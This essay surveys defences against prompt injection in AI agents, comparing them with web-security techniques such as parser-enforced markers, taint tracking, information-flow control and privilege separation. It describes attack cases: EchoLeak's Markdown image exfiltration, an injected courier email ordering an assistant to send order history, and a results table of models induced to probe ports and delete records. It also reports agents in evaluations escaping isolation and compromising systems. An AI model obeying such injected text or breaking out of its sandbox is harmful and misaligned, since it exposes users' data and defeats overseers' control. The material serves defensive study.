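Formatted replies raise a similar problem, because a chat page that shows links and images can't encode all the markup in a reply. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot, as McHugh describes it, the reply contained an image whose web address carried private data to the attacker. Copilot normally removed such links, but it missed another way of writing them in Markdown, the formatting language that many chatbots use. A sanitizer for replies has to cover the whole grammar of the format, as one for web pages does.

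Ordinary code can also block replies that contain known secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defence configurations against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code checked replies before the user saw them and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

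Well-formed text can still do harm. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian showed this with TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant they built for testing. Its model could fetch any web address, including administrative pages that only the server could reach. In April 2026 they tried to make seven models misuse this ability, trying each attack ten times. The last two columns of the table give the results for attacks hidden in a concert review, first with no restrictions and then with a list of permitted addresses in the model's instructions.

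| Model | Probe a port | Leak user records | Delete a record | Trigger an action that returns no text | Hidden in a review | Hidden in a review, with permitted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
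| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten attempts took place in one conversation, so they weren't independent, and small differences mean little. The list stopped all the direct attacks, but Llama did worse with it when the attack came in a review. The review contained a claim that the list now included the administrative page, and Llama treated the claim as true every time.

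No encoder would have prevented this, because the address of the administrative page is as valid as any other. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend letting the model specify only which concert to look up. The application can then check that the concert exists and build the address itself.

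## Marking untrusted text and limiting what it can cause

A sanitizer makes untrusted text harmless by changing it. Saxena also helped design defences that leave the text unchanged and control its effects. These defences mark where the text begins and ends, track where it goes, or withhold privileges from the code that reads it.

### Markers that a parser enforces

A browser turns each page into a tree of elements, attributes and strings. XSS adds branches that the developers didn't write. In *Document Structure Integrity*, Nadji, Saxena and Song (2009) describe a defence (DSI) that lets untrusted text fill places in the tree without changing its shape. They compare it to the prepared statement in SQL. Under the default policy, untrusted text can only be a leaf, the end of a branch. If a kettle review contains a script tag, the browser treats the tag as part of the review's text.

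According to the slides for their conference talk, DSI has four steps:

1. The server identifies which parts of the page came from untrusted sources.
2. It puts a marker before and after each of those parts.
3. The browser reads the markers as it builds the tree, and confines the text between them to the positions that the site's policy allows.
4. While the page runs, the browser tracks the untrusted text through the page's scripts.

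The last step deals with DOM-based XSS. In the slides' example, a page stores "Joe; online" in an attribute, and a script copies the name into the visible page. If the name contains a script tag, an ordinary browser may run it after the copy. A DSI browser still tracks those characters as coming from a user, so it won't turn them into a script.

Fixed markers would be easy to forge, so the server adds a random code to each pair. The browser accepts a closing marker only if its code matches the opening marker's. The slides illustrate this with five-digit binary codes, which an attacker would guess correctly one time in 32. With 64 random bits, the chance would be about one in 18 quintillion.

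The team built DSI into a PHP server and the Konqueror browser. On a vulnerable forum, it stopped all 25 published attacks they tried and left 30 ordinary posts intact. They also tested the default policy on 5,328 flaws reported in real websites, where it prevented 98.4% of attacks. It missed the rest because the test setup recognised untrusted text by exact matching and so failed to mark some of it. The way the setup marked text also caused 1% false positives. DSI added 1.8% to the browser's work and between 1% and 3% to the server's.

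Unlike ScriptGard, DSI needs a modified browser. In return, the parser that builds the page also enforces the boundary, so the defence doesn't rely on a separate model of how browsers behave.

### Markers that a model learns to respect

Developers can mark untrusted text in a prompt the same way, with a random code that attackers can't guess, so they can't forge the markers. But DSI also relies on a parser that never builds a branch of the parse tree from marked text, and a language model has no equivalent.

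StruQ and SecAlign try to supply the missing half through training. StruQ reserves certain markers for the developer, and ordinary code deletes any copies of them from the data. Its creators then train the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct reply ignores it. SecAlign, a later method from some of the same researchers, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt. One reply does the developer's task and the other does the injected task. Training increases the ratio

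p(developer's task | x) / p(injected task | x)

where x is the whole prompt, including the injection, and each p is the probability the model gives to that reply. DSI in effect sets the denominator to zero for every x, because the parser has no rule that would let marked text become a script. Training makes the denominator small for the injections in the training set, and developers have to hope that it stays small for others.

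*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, compares this with a protection in processors. An operating system can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so the processor won't run data that an attacker has written there. The paper reports that persistent attackers have consistently got past trained separation, and conjectures that they always will. The conjecture may be too strong, given how well the newest models have done in public tests. Even perfect separation wouldn't stop attacks that contain no instruction, such as a false payee in a bill.

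### Labels that follow text through a program

To mark untrusted text, a program must first identify it. Most taint trackers start from a list of untrusted sources, such as form fields, and miss any source that isn't on the list. Saxena and colleagues cite a flaw in Google Analytics, where the hostile text arrived through event logs. ScriptGard therefore uses positive taint tracking, which labels text known to be safe, such as the strings developers wrote into the program, and treats everything else as unsafe. If the kettle shop starts importing product descriptions from suppliers, ScriptGard treats the descriptions as untrusted even if nobody updates it.

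ScriptGard records which parts of each string are untrusted. It rewrites the compiled program so that string operations pass through wrapper functions, which update these records. When the server joins a template to a review, the wrapper can record which characters came from the review.

ScriptGard doesn't track data of other types, and if a program converts such data into a string, ScriptGard treats the string as safe, contrary to its own default. Saxena and colleagues found these conversions in 42 of the 23,244 functions they instrumented, or 0.18%. They suggested checking those places with further program analysis or extending the tracking to cover them.

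### Following one email through an agent

Information-flow control adds rules about where labelled data may go and which actions it may influence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES, which labels data for both trust and secrecy.

In a simple version of this approach, a customer asks the shopping assistant to check the kettle order and add the delivery date from the courier's email to a calendar. The email also contains a sentence telling AI assistants to send the order history to a stranger, and the model obeys it. The surrounding program has been keeping these labels:

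| Data | Trusted? | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's request | Yes | The customer |
| The order history | Yes | The customer |
| The courier's email | No | The customer |
| The model's output after reading all three | No | The customer |
| The resulting call to the email tool | No | The customer |

The email tool's policy allows a call only if untrusted data hasn't influenced it and the recipient has permission to see the contents. This call fails both conditions, so the program doesn't send the email, even if no one recognises the injection.

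The fourth row shows why labels blur. When ordinary code copies characters, a tracker can follow each one. In a language model, every output word can depend on every word of the input, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to separate the influences. The safe rule is to combine the labels of all the inputs:

L(output) = L(x₁) ⊔ L(x₂) ⊔ … ⊔ L(xₙ)

Here L is a label, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and ⊔ keeps the lowest trust level and the smallest audience among the inputs. Once the model reads one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including the calendar entry the customer asked for and any honest reply to the courier. Security researchers call this label explosion. If nearly everything ends up with the same label, the program can no longer use labels to decide what to allow.

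CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids much of this problem by separating control flow from data flow, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes it. Control flow is the choice and order of actions. A model plans these actions by writing a short program from the user's request alone, before it has read anything untrusted. For the delivery date, the program might be:

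```
email = inbox.latest(sender="courier")
date = reader("find the delivery date", email)
calendar.add("Kettle delivery", date)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs these lines and checks the calls against a policy. The `reader` function is a second model that reads the email but has no tools and can only return text. The injected sentence might make `reader` return the wrong date, but the program contains no call to the email tool, and nothing in the email can add one. The labels also stay precise, because only `email` and `date` are untrusted.

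FIDES uses a more flexible planner that can hide selected data from the model. Costa and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and report that it performed a wide range of tasks securely, with a "modest loss in utility" compared with agents without guarantees.

FIDES's guarantee covers explicit flows, where data passes directly from one place to another. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai and Wen (2026) point out that untrusted text can also spread when a model rewords it, when it influences a decision, or when an agent stores it in memory and reads it in a later session. Their tool, NeuroTaint, detected flows from untrusted sources to sensitive actions substantially better than FIDES across 400 scenarios drawn from 20 agent frameworks. But NeuroTaint works offline, so it can help a developer discover that an email influenced a payment but can't stop the payment.

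Another approach is to remove one input, run the model again and see whether the proposed action changes. This could show that the courier's email caused the call to the email tool but had no effect on another action. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), also a survey, finds that repeated runs and variables both add substantial delays, so they are hard to use in agents that must respond quickly.

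### Keeping privileges away from exposed code

Privilege separation starts from the assumption that some part of a program will fail. Web developers could already split an application across separate web addresses, since browsers isolate pages from different addresses, but each address cost money and took work to administer. *Privilege Separation in HTML5 Applications* (Akhawe, Saxena and Song, 2012) showed how to create any number of isolated parts with little added expense or administration, using features that browsers already had. Most of the application runs in child pages without privileges. A small parent page holds the privileges and handles requests from the child pages. Akhawe's published code, *html5privsep*, passes these requests along automatically, so an existing application can keep working much as before.

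The team measured the benefit by the size of the trusted computing base, the code that must work correctly for the application to be secure. In their case studies it shrank by a factor of 6 to 10,000, and each application needed fewer than 13 lines of changes specific to it. According to Saxena's *Research Publications* page, Dropbox deployed the design and it influenced Google Store Apps.

Browser extensions had a similar problem. In Firefox at the time, an extension ran with all the user's privileges, so it could read any file or start other programs. In *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, Barth, Saxena and colleagues (2010) studied 25 popular extensions and found that 88% did not need full privileges. They proposed a design, which Google adopted for Chrome, that splits an extension in two. Content scripts interact with web pages and have few privileges, while a core has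 the extension's remaining privileges but no direct contact with pages. The core can use only the permissions the extension's developer requested.

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, later reviewed 100 Chrome extensions and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. Only three extensions had flaws in their content scripts, largely because Chrome also kept those scripts apart from the scripts of the pages they read. They then considered what would happen if an attacker took over a content script that had no known flaw. In 62% of the 61 extensions they examined, the split between content script and core would have protected the core completely. In the other 38%, the core would have used at least some of its privileges at the content script's request.

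Permissions also limited what an attacker could reach. Of the 27 extensions with a flaw in the core, 12 would have given an attacker access to every website the user visited. The others would have exposed less, and four would have exposed nothing, because their developers had asked for few permissions or none. An agent's developer would similarly need to limit what the trusted code can do at the model's request.

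### Checking an agent's actions outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program it runs. The model proposes actions, and trusted code called a reference monitor allows or rejects each one according to a policy. The monitor has to check every way the agent can affect anything important. For the shopping assistant, it might allow emails only to addresses the customer typed. This rule would apply whether the request resulted from an injection, an ordinary mistake or the model's own aims.

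The paper examines eleven real attacks and finds that all of them involved a failure to control information flow. In one, hostile text in a document or website could plant an instruction in ChatGPT's stored memories that made the app leak the user's later conversations. A system that kept labels on untrusted text could have refused to save it as a trusted memory.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger harmful actions:

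| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing the model does next, if the text is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | The contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
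| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing untrusted data, and another reads the data without tools | The values the reader returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | The values the program handles |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The database query or action already chosen from the prompt |

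Context minimization guards against hostile text in the user's own prompt. In one example, a car dealer's chatbot turns a customer's message into a database query and then drops the message, so any demand for a discount is gone before the model writes the quote.

The designs differ in how much they let the agent adapt. An action selector could direct a customer to the returns page but couldn't read the page and explain it. A program written in advance can include a step that reads and summarises the page, but it can't add a new task that the page suggests.

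### Vague requests, useful instructions and harmful contents

Even when leading models resist nearly every attack, some actions may still need a check outside the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models substantially reduce successful attacks, but argues that a model's interpretation of a request shouldn't be the only thing authorising an action. A shop could reasonably trust a robust model to recommend a kettle, since a bad recommendation does little harm. The case for an outside check is much stronger when the agent can move money or send private files.

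A harder objection is that useful agents sometimes have to follow instructions they find. A coding agent reads documentation to learn how to call a service, and the kettle's returns page may say to fill in a form before posting the parcel. A rule against following anything in untrusted text would make such tasks impossible. The paper answers with a comparison to web browsers, which load new scripts all the time but limit what those scripts can do. It cites several mechanisms for this, including Content Security Policy, for which Saxena's AutoCSP generated rules. The comparison is imperfect because a site's owner decides which scripts a page may load, and most come from a known address, while an agent may find an instruction of unclear origin partway through a task that nobody fully specified.

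Information-flow control allows exceptions through endorsement, which treats selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. An agent might endorse documentation that has a valid signature from the service's maker. The signature shows who wrote the documentation but not whether its advice is safe, so the monitor still has to check the actions that follow.

The monitor also needs a policy, but users give vague requests. "Sort out my kettle order" might authorise an email to the shop, a cancellation or a refund request. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent's permissions have to follow from each request and may need to change as the task develops. Ideally, the formal policy would allow and forbid exactly what the user's words do in every situation the agent could reach. No program can fully check this, because the words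 are ambiguous. For example, someone has to decide what counts as "sensitive" before a monitor can enforce a rule against sharing sensitive data.

A language model can draft the policy, but the monitor will then enforce any mistakes the model makes. Using a second model as the monitor brings back the uncertainty that the design was meant to remove. As a modest solution, the shop could let the model suggest permissions from a short menu and have the customer approve any that involve money. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the shop should rarely ask for approval.

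Even when a policy is correct, an action it allows can carry harmful content. In another of their examples, a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to their boss. A plan made in advance fixes the tools and the recipient, but an injection in a calendar entry can still change what the email says. Restricting the format helps when the answer is a number, a date, or yes or no. A free-text summary can't be restricted this way, so the agent can instead show the user a draft or label the passages that came from outside.

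Another objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a way past its restrictions without any attacker. The position paper discusses a recent incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, run with some safeguards switched off, got past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. The paper attributes this to excessive access and incomplete checks on a shared service, and concludes that designers must cover indirect routes as well as direct ones. The diagnosis is fair, but it also shows how much the approach requires of the people who build the restrictions.

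Tighter restrictions also rule out some legitimate work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend designing agents for narrower jobs. The shop could remove the email tool from the assistant that reads reviews, but customers could then no longer make requests that need both, such as sending a friend a summary of the reviews. A program written in advance could restore that feature and take the friend's address from the customer's request, though a hostile review could still distort the summary.
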